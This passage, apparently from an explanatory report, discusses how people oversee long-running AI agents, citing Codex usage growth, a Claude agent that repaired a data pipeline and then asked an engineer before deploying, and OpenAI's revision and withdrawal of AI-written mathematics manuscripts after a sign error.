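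Large requests have also become more common outside OpenAI. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed how OpenAI's customers and staff used Codex, its coding agent. During the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. Each week, more than a tenth of users managed three or more agents at once. These figures describe what people asked agents to do, not how much of it the agents completed.

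Some companies let an agent work at length but leave the final decision to a person. In an example from Anthropic described by The Rundown AI, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer reviews the work just before a mistake would affect other people, and doesn't have to approve every command.

Review after publication is riskier because other work may already depend on the result. When OpenAI released a large collection of AI-written mathematics on 6 October, it included computer-checkable versions of many but not all of the proofs. The next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others. It withdrew the three because of a sign error in one argument, which had also undermined work that relied on it.
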